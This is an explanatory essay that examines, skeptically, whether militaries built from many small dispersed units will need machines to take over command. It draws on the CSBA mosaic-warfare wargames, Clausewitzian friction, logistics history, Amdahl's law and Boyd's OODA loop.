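# Will coordinating dispersed forces require automated command? The skeptical case

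## The claim that dispersed forces will need automated command

Automated command is the use of a machine to set a military force's aims, assign its units to tasks or order them into action without a person deciding each case. US commanders still describe such decisions as human ones, but a number of officers and analysts, many of them American, expect machines to take them over. Aircraft carriers and armored brigades are easy to find, and Chinese and Russian missiles can now reach them from far away. Planners therefore want to replace some of these formations with many small units, often without crews, spread over a wide area. Such a force might need more coordination than human commanders and their staffs can supply, and an enemy who let machines do the coordinating might act faster. The forcing argument holds that militaries will therefore automate command because they will have no choice.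 Skeptics accept much of this description but reject the conclusion.

### Command, control and what a machine might take over

Military writers usually treat command and control as one thing. Hinote (2024), in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, defines the pair as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces in accomplishing a mission, then uses "command" to mean both. The question of automation requires separating the two. Command means deciding what a force should do, with what priorities and at what risk, and answering for the result. A brigade commander exercises command by deciding to hold a bridge and give up the village beyond it. Control means directing and adjusting units so that they carry out what command has decided. An operations officer exercises control by telling a company to wait twenty minutes because the unit on its flank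 is late.

Machines already help with both. Decision support is software that sorts data, proposes targets or drafts plans for a person who decides. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a case at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, where an AI system was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander. Weapon autonomy, by contrast, means that a weapon or drone completes part of its task without a person steering it. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a speech that some drones in Ukraine use computer vision to keep flying toward a target after they lose their communications link (reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, in September 2026).

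Automated command has no such familiar example, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose that software at an air-defense headquarters now ranks the port above the airfield and orders two missile batteries to move accordingly, and the duty officer learns of it afterwards. The weapons themselves need no autonomy. Conversely, a drone that finds its own way to a tank commands nothing. People who cite autonomous drones as proof that machine command has arrived are confusing autonomous weapons with automated command.

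### Mosaic warfare

Mosaic warfare is a US concept for fighting with many small units that commanders can combine and recombine, instead of a few large, multi-purpose platforms. It comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) developed the concept in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a US research institute. DARPA sponsored the study, and Patt had earlier been deputy director of the DARPA office that announced the concept.

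They object that the present US force fights in a few expensive packages. A destroyer carries its own sensors, weapons and command post, and can do a whole job alone. It also costs too much to lose, so other ships have to guard it, and an enemy can predict how the group will fight. Clark and colleagues would keep most traditional units but break up some of them. A frigate with several uncrewed vessels could replace three destroyers. A single strike fighter could direct a group of missiles and of drones that carry sensors and jammers. Commanders would combine these pieces into a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result) and could recombine them during the operation. The aim is to give enemy commanders more problems than they can solve in time, and to rely less on destroying their forces.

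The proposal pairs this force with what Clark and colleagues call human command and machine control. A commander decides on an approach and enters the tasks into a computer, with the place, timing, priority and acceptable risk of each, and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The control system identifies the units it can communicate with, and the commander picks which of them it may use. Each unit reports how near it is and what it can contribute. The system then runs a kind of auction, matching units to tasks much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers to passengers, and proposes one or more courses of action. The commander accepts one, or changes the tasks and runs the system again. Human staffs would send the resulting orders at first, though the system could later send them itself.

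By the definitions above, the machine in this design has a large share of control and no command. Clark and colleagues draw the same line. They say their design needs only narrow AI that performs particular functions. They mention a system that would determine what tasks need doing, write its own task orders and approve its own plan only as a contrast, and they class it as general AI.

The arrangement still has a weakness, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge. A commander can review only so many plans, which puts a "natural upper limit" on the tasks one person can manage. Units may also move, lose contact or be destroyed while the commander is still reading. Clark and colleagues expect this delay to be much shorter than with traditional planning. They also have the system divide a large force into cells, each under its own commander, with junior leaders taking charge of forces they could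 not have handled without the software. Their answer to overload therefore includes more human commanders, which would not satisfy someone who thinks even the shorter delay would be fatal.

### What the wargames compared

CSBA ran three wargames set in about 2035. The first involved an evacuation and support for the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the second involved a regional power attacking US allies. In the third and hardest, US forces had to degrade a network of radars, aircraft and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. Two US teams played each scenario with forces of roughly equal total capability. The Traditional team had the force that current Pentagon plans would produce, and its planners built their own force packages and tactics. The Mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells. The planning cells used a simplified control system that offered three courses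 of action at a time.

The Mosaic players took to the system quickly. They regarded its plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their effort adjusting them, so they planned faster than the Traditional team and their planning times varied less. They also ran more operations at once. In the third game, both teams tried to attack the enemy across the whole theater at the same time, but only the Mosaic team succeeded, reaching its objectives after two of the three phases. It lost more units than the Traditional team, but these were mostly small or uncrewed and cost less than a third as much in total as the Traditional team's losses. The Traditional team, meanwhile, took so long to plan its fifth turn that it had no time left for a sixth.

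This evidence is weaker than it sounds, and Clark and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. The enemy followed a script, which the umpires could adjust, and there was no live opponent, so the games could not show whether a complex force slows an enemy's decisions, the main benefit the concept promises. The designers also assumed that the problems of logistics, communications, AI control and autonomous systems were already solved. The Mosaic cells had more people in total than the Traditional team, which may explain some of the extra operations. The stand-in control system could not simulate combat as a real one would, yet players tended to accept its plans without much questioning. A player who rejected a plan could not write another by hand, only change the tasks and run the system again. The games show that officers and planners will use such a tool under those rules, but they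 provide little evidence about whether the trust was deserved.

The forcing argument has a bigger gap, because the games changed the force and the planning method together. No team ran a mosaic force with an ordinary staff or a traditional force with the planning software, although Clark and colleagues concede that the Traditional team might have planned faster with a modeling tool. The results therefore cannot separate the benefit of small units from that of the software, let alone show that the small units made the software necessary.

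The third game suggests that delegating to people can provide some of the same benefit as the software. The difference in the number of simultaneous actions narrowed in that game. Clark and colleagues attributed this largely to returning Traditional players who now assumed that subordinate crewed units would act more independently under mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and limits and letting them choose the method. That freed the planners to work on the larger scheme, but once losses mounted, the team went back to planning tactics in detail and slowed down again. None of the teams let a machine command, so the games did not test automated command itself.

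### The forcing argument, step by step

Clark and colleagues provide most of the premises of the forcing argument and stop before its conclusion. In full it goes like this:

1. Forces will contain many more units. This is an empirical claim, and a well-supported one for drones. Ukraine assembled about 3.5 million of them in a year, according to Adevărul's *Un nou tip de război se derulează în Ucraina*, a Romanian newspaper article from 2026.
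2. More units can combine in more ways. This is arithmetic. If any sensor can work with any command post and any weapon, three sensors, two command posts and four weapons give 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible kill chains. Double the number of each and there are 192.
3. More combinations mean more decisions per hour. This is an inference.
4. The decisions will come faster than human commanders and staffs can make them. This is an empirical claim that exercises could test, though the answer will depend on how the staff is organized and what software it has.
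5. An enemy will automate its command and gain a decisive advantage in speed. This is a forecast, with an empirical claim inside it about what speed is worth.
6. Hence armed forces must automate command or lose. This is an inference from all the rest.

The argument depends heavily on step 3, though the step looks harmless. CSBA scored the complexity of each force package by the natural logarithm of its number of possible kill chains, and in the third game the lower quartile of the Mosaic scores lay above the upper quartile of the Traditional ones. But this measure counts options, and having 192 possible chains does not require anyone to make 192 decisions. A headquarters is overloaded by the coordination load, meaning the number and urgency of the adjustments that units need from one another or from above. A thousand drones that each watch their own stretch of road may need very few. Adevărul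 puts the number of remotely controlled drones launched at the front in Ukraine at about 200,000 a month, and most of today's uncrewed systems still depend on a human operator. So far, then, forces have used drones in great numbers under human control. A defender of the argument can answer that these drones mostly fly separate missions, whereas a mosaic force gets its advantage from recombining, so its coordination load should rise with its size. That seems a fair reply, but it is a prediction about a force that does not exist yet.

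Step 6 has a different problem. If steps 1 to 5 are true for matching units to tasks and keeping them out of each other's way, armed forces will need machines for control, as Clark and colleagues recommend. But they will need automated command only if the minutes a person spends setting priorities and approving a plan are themselves enough to lose the battle. Several prominent statements from 2026 bear on this premise, and they differ greatly in how much they recommend handing over to machines.

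### How much authority the recent statements give to machines

Caine's speech of 16 September 2026 gives the least support for automated command. He told an Air & Space Forces Association conference that advantage will go to the side that sees, understands, decides and acts first. This sequence is close to the OODA loop, the strategist John Boyd's model of conflict as repeated observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Caine's claim supports the part of step 5 about speed, but in MeriTalk's account he does not call for machines to command anything. Apart from the drones in Ukraine, his main example is the rescue of two soldiers whose Apache helicopter crashed near Oman in June. Service members used AI to turn a mass of data into a clear picture of the sea, and uncrewed vessels took part in the rescue. That is decision support plus some autonomy in the vessels, not automated command.

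Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, goes further in a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, which lists hypotheses about who should decide what. People should decide whether to go to war, whether to use lethal force and within what limits, and when to stop early. People and machines should share the choice of strategy and tactics. Machines should identify targets and match weapons to them, with a person able to veto either. Under the definitions used here, identifying targets and matching weapons to them is automated command at a low level whenever nobody uses the veto, because the machine has then assigned a force to a target without a person deciding the case. Hinote also wants trained staff who can correct the algorithms while the fighting continues, because he expects surprises when software trained in simulations is first used in real combat.

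David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, said on a podcast in October 2026 that by 2030 there will be AI staff officers and the beginning of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems". TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reports that he had described in May how this might work, with autonomous sensors sending data to a central command system that directs weapons with little or no human involvement. A staff officer advises a commander and does not replace one, but a central system that directs weapons on its own is automated command, at least over the conduct of a battle.

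His reason appears in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Autonomous Battlefield and Why the U.S. Military Isn’t Ready for It*. In it, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) predict uncrewed units of platoon or even battalion size that coordinate without human intervention, and write that the side that "waits for human approval before acting will lose". Yet they still leave a good deal to people. In Adevărul's summary, the systems choose their actions within limits that the commander has set. Kurir's *Bivši šef CIA otkrio šta nas čeka 2030*, a Serbian report on the forecast, adds that a human still determines the mission, and that Petraeus and Flanagan want decisions about life and death to remain essentially human, above all in democracies. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that waiting for approval loses, unless people decide beforehand by setting the mission and rules, and the machine settles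 each case. This is probably what they mean. The commander would then choose the aim, and the machine would assign forces and order strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, takes the opposite position on ordering strikes. TechSpot quotes him as saying that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

The military historian James Lacey gives machines the most control. His August 2026 essay, *Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026), argues that after 2030 artificial intelligence will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements. In Lacey's view, a country will lose if it keeps people "in the loop", where they must approve each decision, or "on the loop", where they can only stop one. Even Hinote's veto would be too slow by this reasoning. People would contribute only in advance, by understanding war deeply enough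 to give the machine a sound statement of the commander's intent.

Lacey's propositions, however, require artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means models that perform every cognitive task at least as well as humans and go on improving themselves without human help. He expects it by 2035 at the latest, having doubled the longest of the timelines he cites, all from heads of AI companies, to allow for optimism. If AGI does arrive, his is the strongest version of the forcing argument, because it closes the gap at step 6. When a machine judges both better and faster than any general, a person who has to approve its plans adds only delay. But AGI would also make steps 1 to 4 nearly irrelevant, because such a machine would be the better commander whether it had ten ships or ten thousand drones. Lacey's essay is thus an argument from machine superiority, and it gives no separate reason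 to think that dispersal will require automated command before such machines exist.

The skeptical arguments challenge different steps in the chain. Friction and logistics count against step 3, since units waiting for fuel have little use for new orders every minute. They also count against the value of speed in step 5. Hierarchy, doctrine and mission command count against steps 3 and 4. Jamming counts against step 6, because a central machine cannot direct units it cannot reach. Automated systems' continued dependence on human judgment also counts against step 6. The commercial and institutional interests behind talk of machine-speed war weaken the testimony for steps 4 and 5, and the study of military rivalry casts doubt on the claim that an enemy's automation would force the other side to automate too.

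## Friction, logistics and the time an operation takes

Deciding takes up only part of the time between noticing a problem and acting on it. Troops then have to receive the order, collect fuel and ammunition, and travel to where they are needed. If those steps take most of the time, a machine that decides a hundred times faster than a general will not make the operation even twice as fast. This objection applies to steps 3 and 5 of the forcing argument, which concern how many decisions a force needs and what speed is worth.

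### Friction in Clausewitz

The objection starts from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who used the word "friction" for the small difficulties that add up in war and make action slower and less certain than plans assume. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he writes in *On War*. He compares a general to a traveler who, at the end of the day, expects an easy ride along the high road for the last two stages of his journey. At the next station the traveler finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads get worse, night falls, and he is glad to reach a miserable inn. None of these troubles was serious, and he could not have listed them all beforehand.

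Friction affects every part of an army at once. A battalion consists of individual men, and even the least important of them can hold up the rest. Danger, exhaustion and chance make this worse. Clausewitz's example of chance is the weather. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. If the general had spent an hour deciding on that march, a hypothetical figure added here to Clausewitz's example, the decision would account for a quarter of the total time on a dry day but only a ninth in the rain. Deciding instantly would therefore save a smaller share of the total time in the rain.

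In the next chapter, which Clausewitz Studies reproduces, Clausewitz writes that only an army's habituation to war eases this friction, and that a commander cannot always have an army with that experience. He also tells generals not to expect a precision that friction makes impossible. But he wrote before radio, radar and computers, which may have changed this.

### Why Watts expects friction to survive new technology

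In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (2004), a retired US Air Force officer, expects technology to reduce friction in some places while it grows in others, often where nobody predicted it. He is arguing against some American officers who predicted in the 1990s that sensors and networks would soon let a commander see everything on a battlefield. His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, where he had led part of a large study of air power. The war is a good test because the US-led coalition had far better equipment than Iraq and won overwhelmingly.

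In the 1991 Gulf War, the main source of friction in the coalition's air attacks on Iraq's nuclear weapons program was identifying the targets. Laser-guided bombs could hit individual aircraft shelters, but after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Iraqis had switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, dispersed the work and built decoys. In the final days of the war, the coalition had still not identified even half of the sites. Choosing between known buildings more quickly would not have helped.

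The ground offensive shows the same thing over hours and days. It began at about 4 a.m. on February 24, and the heavy armored units were to follow a day later. By 8:40 a.m. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theater commander, had reports of demolitions in Kuwait City, which suggested the Iraqis were about to leave. He asked the commander of Third Army about attacking early, and the heavy units moved off at 3 p.m. But at dusk the commander of VII Corps consulted his three division commanders and halted until daybreak, which Schwarzkopf had not intended. The weather was among the worst of the campaign. The Iraqis began a general withdrawal the following night, while coalition commanders still expected them to stand and fight. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know where his own leading units were. Part of the Republican Guard, which the offensive was meant to destroy, escaped and threatened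 Kuwait again in 1994.

The halt was a human decision, and supporters of automated command could fairly argue that a machine might have kept the corps moving that night. But the tanks would still have had to drive through the dark and bad weather, and the machine would have planned with the same reports missing.

Watts traces friction to three sources. The first is the physical and mental limits of people under stress. The second is the scattering of information across places and times, so that some of what a commander needs is always out of reach. The third is the nonlinearity of combat, meaning that small differences nobody noticed can have very large effects. He also writes that the presence of humans is enough to make friction permanent. Automating command would replace the commander but leave the drivers, the mechanics and the enemy in place. It would also do nothing about nonlinearity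 or scattered information; for example, a computer at headquarters cannot use a report that a lost patrol has not sent.

Watts is more convincing about the past than about the future. For future wars he has to argue indirectly, from the repeated failure to prevent surprise attacks and from parallels with economics and biology. He also believes that the gap in friction between winner and loser was about as large in 1991 as in the German invasion of France in 1940, but he concedes that nobody can measure it precisely. He gives good reasons to think friction will persist, but he doesn't show how much of it better command software could remove. More recent work also supports the view that it will persist. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (*Naval War College Review*, 2024) argues that sensors, networks and autonomy appear to reduce some kinds of friction while they amplify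 others and perhaps add new ones. *1+1 ≠ 2*, an article about NATO's armed forces, describes one of the new kinds as "digital friction", the strain on operations from relying too heavily on networks.

### How supply has set the pace of campaigns

Supply is easier to measure than friction, because historians can count trains and tons. The best-known study is Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War*. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”* (2021) summarizes its argument that most armies before 1914 needed a continuous line of supply from home only when they stopped. They lived on local food and fodder, and when these ran short they tended to march on to country they had not yet stripped.

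A motorized army has the opposite problem, because the farther it advances, the less its trucks can bring. In *Efficiency of transport on Military Roads*, Davie calculates this for a fleet that travels 75 miles a day. A fleet that can deliver 2,400 tons to a point one day away can deliver 1,200 tons at two days, 600 at four and only 240 at ten, because each load keeps the trucks on the road longer. Davie estimates that motor vehicles in the Second World War could typically sustain an army at a distance of around 500 miles.

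The orders for the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 called for an advance to a line between 600 and 900 miles from the start, and each army group had a single railway line behind it. The military history site Weapons and Warfare, drawing on van Creveld, describes a truck fleet of some 2,000 different types, many of them taken from occupied countries. To reach Moscow by road instead of rail, the Germans would have needed at least ten times as many vehicles as they had. Field Marshal Fedor von Bock needed 30 trains a day to build up stocks for the attack on Moscow, but he got 18 at best, according to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR's railway system*. Faster planning at headquarters would not have given him more trains.

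Historians disagree about why the railways fell short. Davie (2024) blames unrepaired damage to signaling equipment and locomotive depots, and a campaign that lasted much longer than expected. Converting Soviet track to the German gauge seems a less likely cause, because research he cites shows that the Germans had converted 16,000 kilometers by August and were already unloading supplies at Orsha, well on the way to Moscow. Either way the limit was physical, but human decisions had helped to create it. Hitler made it worse by sending a panzer group south to help take Kiev, along with 5,000 tons of truck capacity. Better decisions might have eased the shortage, though it is much less clear that faster ones would have.

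The Red Army offers some evidence for the other side. By December 1941 it had lost factories and territory and was short of supplies. In a separate article, Davie (2024) argues that the Soviet center's "just in time" approach to supplying the Fronts (army groups) made the most of limited supplies and kept up a high tempo of operations. So central coordination can get more fighting out of the same stocks. But the Soviets did this with human staffs and 1940s equipment, so it is hardly evidence that such coordination requires a machine.

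Supply limits the pace of a campaign but does not decide who wins it. In *War of the accountants*, a chapter of his book, van Creveld (2023) finds no very clear connection between the amount of preparation behind a campaign and its success. Napoleon won in 1805 with fewer than half the wagons he wanted. He prepared his invasion of Russia more thoroughly than anyone had prepared a war before, and it was a disaster. The effects of supply are also sometimes hard to separate from those of enemy action. *The Tyranny of Logistics* attributes the Allied armies' halt near the German border in mid-September 1944 partly to supply shortages and partly to stiffer German resistance.

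None of this history is about forces made of many small, dispersed units. The CSBA wargames did not test how to supply such forces, because their designers assumed that the logistics worked. A small drone needs far fewer supplies than a tank, but a force spread over a wide area has more places to supply, and people or vehicles still have to bring the batteries, munitions and spare parts. A computer could plan those deliveries well, but that would be control rather than command, because someone else has already decided which units matter most.

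### Two formulas for what faster decisions can gain

Let p be the share of an operation's time that goes to deciding, and let s be how many times faster the deciding becomes. If nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term (1 − p) is the share of the original time that stays the same, and p/s is the share that deciding still takes once it is sped up. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much time a program saves when only part of it runs faster.

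In an invented example, an air force needs 24 hours to find a target, choose how to attack it, load the aircraft, fly the mission and check the damage. Six of those hours go to deciding, so p = 0.25. If software makes the decisions 100 times faster, they take less than four minutes. The speed-up for the whole cycle is 1 / (0.75 + 0.0025), or about 1.33, because the other 18 hours remain. Instant decisions would give the same speed-up to two decimal places. Halving the other 18 hours instead would cut the cycle to 15 hours, a speed-up of 1.6.

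The result depends mostly on p, as the following figures show.

| Share of time spent deciding | Speed-up if deciding is 10 times faster | Speed-up if deciding is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.25 | 100 |

The second formula concerns a force's daily output. When work passes through several stages, long-run output equals the rate of the slowest stage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software nominates 1,000 targets a day and the air force has the aircraft and munitions to strike 400. If better software nominates 10,000, the air force will still strike 400, and the list of targets waiting will grow faster. But if the staff could approve only 200 a day, the staff would be the bottleneck, and doubling its speed would double the number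 of strikes. Whether automated command would help therefore depends on which stage is slowest. *1+1 ≠ 2* points to ammunition as one likely bottleneck, citing analysts who consider American stockpiles far too small for a modern war. The strike rates of the 2026 war with Iran, covered later, allow a check against a real campaign.

### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The time formula assumes that faster deciding doesn't change how long the other stages take, but often it will. A program that plans the strike might also send the tanker aircraft to a better place or load the right bombs before the crews ask for them. If this cut the other 18 hours to 12, the whole cycle would take about 12 hours and the speed-up would be 2 instead of 1.33. This is probably the best argument for machine planning in the physical parts of war, because the skeptics' own evidence supports it. The more logistics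 limits an operation, the more there is to gain from organizing logistics well. But the gain comes from the quality of the plan, so a person can take ten minutes to approve it without losing much of the benefit.

The formula can also overstate the benefit of faster decisions. If the staff decides while ground crews are fueling the aircraft, eliminating the staff's decision time may not shorten the operation.

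Average times also don't show whether an operation will meet a deadline. If a mobile missile launcher will leave its position after 20 hours, the 18-hour cycle is fast enough to catch it and the 24-hour cycle isn't, although the speed-up is only 1.33. Either cycle is fast enough if the launcher stays for 30 hours, and both are too slow if it stays for ten. The extra speed therefore matters for targets that stay between about 18 and 24 hours. Its value depends on how many important targets fall into that range, which a formula can't determine.

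The most serious problem is that p depends on when the clock starts. Suppose loaded aircraft are already circling near the launcher. The flight and the attack take ten minutes, and headquarters takes 30 minutes to approve the strike. Deciding is now 75 percent of the cycle, and making it 100 times faster cuts the total from 40 minutes to a little over ten, a speed-up of 3.9. The air force has done the slow physical work in advance. A mosaic force would try to do the same by spreading armed units widely, so that one is usually close to any target. Proponents of the forcing argument therefore have a good reply to the 24-hour example.

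An air force can respond faster to a few urgent targets by keeping aircraft circling all day, but these aircraft use fuel and crews and cannot bomb anything else while they wait. The total number of strikes still depends on tankers, maintenance and munitions. Only the urgent targets need a quick decision, and a commander can often make it beforehand by telling crews what they may attack without asking.

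### Missile defense and cyber defense

Deciding does take up most of the time in some cases, most clearly in close-in defense against missiles, because the launchers are already loaded and in place and the radar is already on. If deciding takes 80 percent of the cycle, making it 100 times faster makes the whole cycle about 4.8 times faster.

A hypersonic missile flies at five times the speed of sound or more, which near sea level means at least about 1,700 meters a second. Suppose, using invented times, that a ship's crew needs 20 seconds from detecting such a missile to launching an interceptor, and that 16 of those seconds go to deciding. At 1,700 meters a second, the missile flies 34 kilometers in that time. If the decision were nearly instant, the crew would launch after about four seconds, when the missile had flown only seven kilometers. The interceptor would have a much better chance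 with the missile 27 kilometers farther away, and better logistics could not produce the same gain.

Hughes (2020), a US Air Force pilot, expects in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* that hypersonic weapons will force people out of many lethal decisions. He accepts the pressure toward automation but thinks it will make the fog of war worse. Pentagon policy at the time required a person to approve offensive lethal decisions and allowed human supervision without approval only for systems defending crewed sites. He doubts that either rule guarantees much human control. A person with a few seconds to decide may approve whatever the machine recommends, and a supervisor may trust it too much to intervene. He illustrates the danger of short decision times with the US Patriot batteries that fired on friendly forces in 2003 and the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner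 in 1988. Deciding faster on the same mistaken identification would not have prevented either error.

Skeptics should still concede this case. A system that selects incoming missiles and assigns interceptors to them, with nobody deciding each shot, is automated command at a low level under the definitions used here, and a slower system may get the crew killed. But the case is narrow, because people have chosen beforehand what the system protects and when it may fire. In the previous section's hypothetical case, by contrast, the two batteries that software sent to the port would have to pack up, drive there and set up again. If that takes five hours, it makes little difference whether the decision to send them took one minute or ten.

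Cyber defense requires no physical transport. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year in about 2021 and to a month in 2025. In 2026 it fell below a week and then below a day. The tracker projects that it will reach an hour later in 2026 and one minute by 2028.

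The trend shows only how fast attackers move, not how defenders spend their time. A defender has to write, test and install a repair, and if those steps are slow, instant approval will not help much. The Cipher Brief article gives some reason to think that approval is becoming the larger part of the defender's time, because AI tools now write repairs as well as find flaws, then wait for a person to review them. Suppose, for illustration, that the review takes 40 minutes and everything else takes ten. Review is again 80 percent of the cycle, and making it 100 times faster cuts the total from 50 minutes to about ten. Either total is fast enough against an attacker who needs a day, but only the automated defense would be finished in time against one who needs half an hour.

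The article also claims that an enemy who removes people from the loop could be faster by orders of magnitude. As the table shows, even a hundredfold gain is possible only if decisions took up more than 99 percent of the original cycle. That may be true in software, where observing and acting take almost no time, but it is hard to see how it could be true of an operation that includes a day of driving, loading and flying. The article does limit its case to particular decisions in particular environments, and it says that people add real value in planning and logistics.

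### When friction favors speed

Friction can still be a reason to decide quickly, because the enemy suffers from it too. Watts's main conclusion is that the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' friction, whatever its absolute level. John Boyd went further in his notes on Clausewitz and asked why a commander should not also magnify the enemy's friction, according to RealClearWorld's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023).

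The German attack on France in May 1940 shows how this can work. The Germans sent most of their armor through the Ardennes, which the Allies thought impassable. On the morning of May 13, the third day of the campaign by Watts's count, French commanders still expected the main attack farther north, through central Belgium. Once across the Meuse, General Heinz Guderian pressed on with less than two-thirds of his forces and ignored the threat to his flanks. By May 15, French orders were out of date when they arrived, and Watts compares the situation to a chess game in which one player gets two moves for each of the opponent's.

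This supports step 5 of the forcing argument up to a point. Acting faster than the enemy can gain far more than the hours first saved, because each late response makes the next one later. But Guderian's speed came from tanks that kept moving and from his willingness to take a risk that other generals would have refused. Quick staff work would have helped him little if the tanks had stopped for fuel. The French were slow largely because they had misunderstood the attack, and a faster staff with the same misunderstanding would still have sent the reserves to the wrong place.

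Friction makes speed more valuable when the forces are ready to move, the information is sound but will soon be out of date, and the enemy has not yet recovered from the last blow. Speed also helps after a plan breaks down, when a staff has an advantage if it can quickly work out what to do with the units that did arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, supports using AI in army planning for similar reasons. He argues that a force has to act effectively before its enemy does to keep the initiative. He also holds, following Clausewitz, that the enemy's reactions, the morale of the troops and unreliable reports cannot be reduced to calculation, and he would leave the final judgment to people.

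Fast planning can do harm when an order takes much longer to carry out than to make. Suppose headquarters had software that produced a better plan every hour while Clausewitz's battalion was on its eight-hour march through the rain. Each plan might be an improvement on paper, but if each one sent the battalion down a different road, it would waste some of the marching already done, and the battalion might never arrive. A sensible commander would ignore most of the new plans and change the order only when the gain was clearly larger than the time and effort lost by turning around. Slow-moving units can therefore use far fewer decisions per hour than a machine could make. Small drones can use more because they change direction easily, though their batteries limit how long they can keep doing so.

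## The OODA loop and the case for deciding faster

Officers who argue for faster decisions often appeal to the OODA loop of John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel. In the popular version, whoever observes, orients, decides and acts faster than the enemy gains an advantage that grows each time through the loop. On this view, a machine that decides in a second would be very hard to beat, as step 5 of the forcing argument predicts. But Boyd kept revising the idea for about twenty years, and his final version supports automated command much less than the popular one.

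### From air combat to the briefings

Boyd spent six years teaching and studying air tactics at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School. He had a standing $40 bet that he could get behind any other pilot within 40 seconds, and he never lost it, according to Grant Hammond, who edited his briefings. Later he and the mathematician Tom Christie compared how American and Soviet fighters performed at different speeds and altitudes. Boyd concluded that a pilot needs an aircraft that can gain and lose energy faster than the opponent's while out-turning it. He called the resulting abrupt changes "fast transients". They let a pilot stay behind a defender who is turning hard, or force an attacker to overshoot.

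Boyd then applied this to war in general. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of his 1987 slides, advises a force to work at a faster tempo than its enemy or, better, to get inside the enemy's loop. His three examples are the American F-86 fighter against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea, an Israeli raid in 1976 and the German attack on France in 1940. That is a big jump in scale, from a dogfight involving a few pilots for a few minutes to a campaign involving millions of soldiers for six weeks.

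Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces how the idea spread. It arguably shaped the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* of 1989. From the mid-1990s it also influenced network-centric warfare, a set of concepts for linking sensors, commanders and weapons to shorten decision cycles. Over the same period, Boyd came to put less weight on speed and more on how people make sense of what they see.

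### The steps and paths of the full diagram

Boyd still described the loop as four steps in a row as late as 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article by his former collaborator Chet Richards. He settled on the full diagram only while preparing his last briefing, which he finished in 1995.

A hypothetical infantry captain guarding a bridge at night can illustrate the loop. Observation covers the unfolding situation, information from outside and the results of earlier actions. The captain hears engines, has a message that a friendly convoy is running late, and sees that nobody has answered her signal flare. Orientation is working out what this means. The corrected diagram in Air University's *Errata* lists its components as cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis, which for Boyd meant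 taking old ideas apart and building new ones from the pieces. A captain who has survived an ambush will interpret the sound of the engines differently from one who hasn't.

Boyd labeled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". The captain supposes that the vehicles are friendly and sends a soldier forward to check. The soldier's report gives her a new observation. Feedback paths like this one make the diagram a loop. Without them, the captain would only be acting on her first guess.

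*The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, also describes two shortcuts, called "implicit guidance and control," that run from orientation straight to observation and to action. Through the first, the captain's expectations guide where she looks. Through the second, trained people act without stopping to choose, as when they dive for cover from an incoming shell. The second shortcut skips the decision step, so if an experienced crew already acts this way, a machine that decides faster has little decision time to save.

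Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes the other three. Someone with a mistaken picture of the situation will look in the wrong place, choose among the wrong options and misread the result. Boyd also scorned the armed forces' response to command failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980. They wanted better sensors, more computers and more satellites, tied into one giant command system, whereas he wanted people with enough shared experience to need few explicit messages. This makes him an odd authority to cite for a central machine commander, though his objection does not prove that the computers of 2026 would fail.

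### Three claims about speed

People often reduce Boyd's work to the rule that "the shorter OODA loop always wins", as INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) puts it. The rule combines separate claims about dogfights, campaigns and automation, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

The best-supported claim is that faster cycles win dogfights. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Daniels (2021) accepts that the loop suits a contest between two similar aircraft with few inputs. Even there, speed is hard to separate from understanding. American pilots over Vietnam had radar and guided missiles, but Raska notes that the Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12 percent of the time, and that the Navy's pilots improved dramatically after it began realistic combat training in 1969. That training taught pilots to understand what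 they saw, and presumably also made them quicker.

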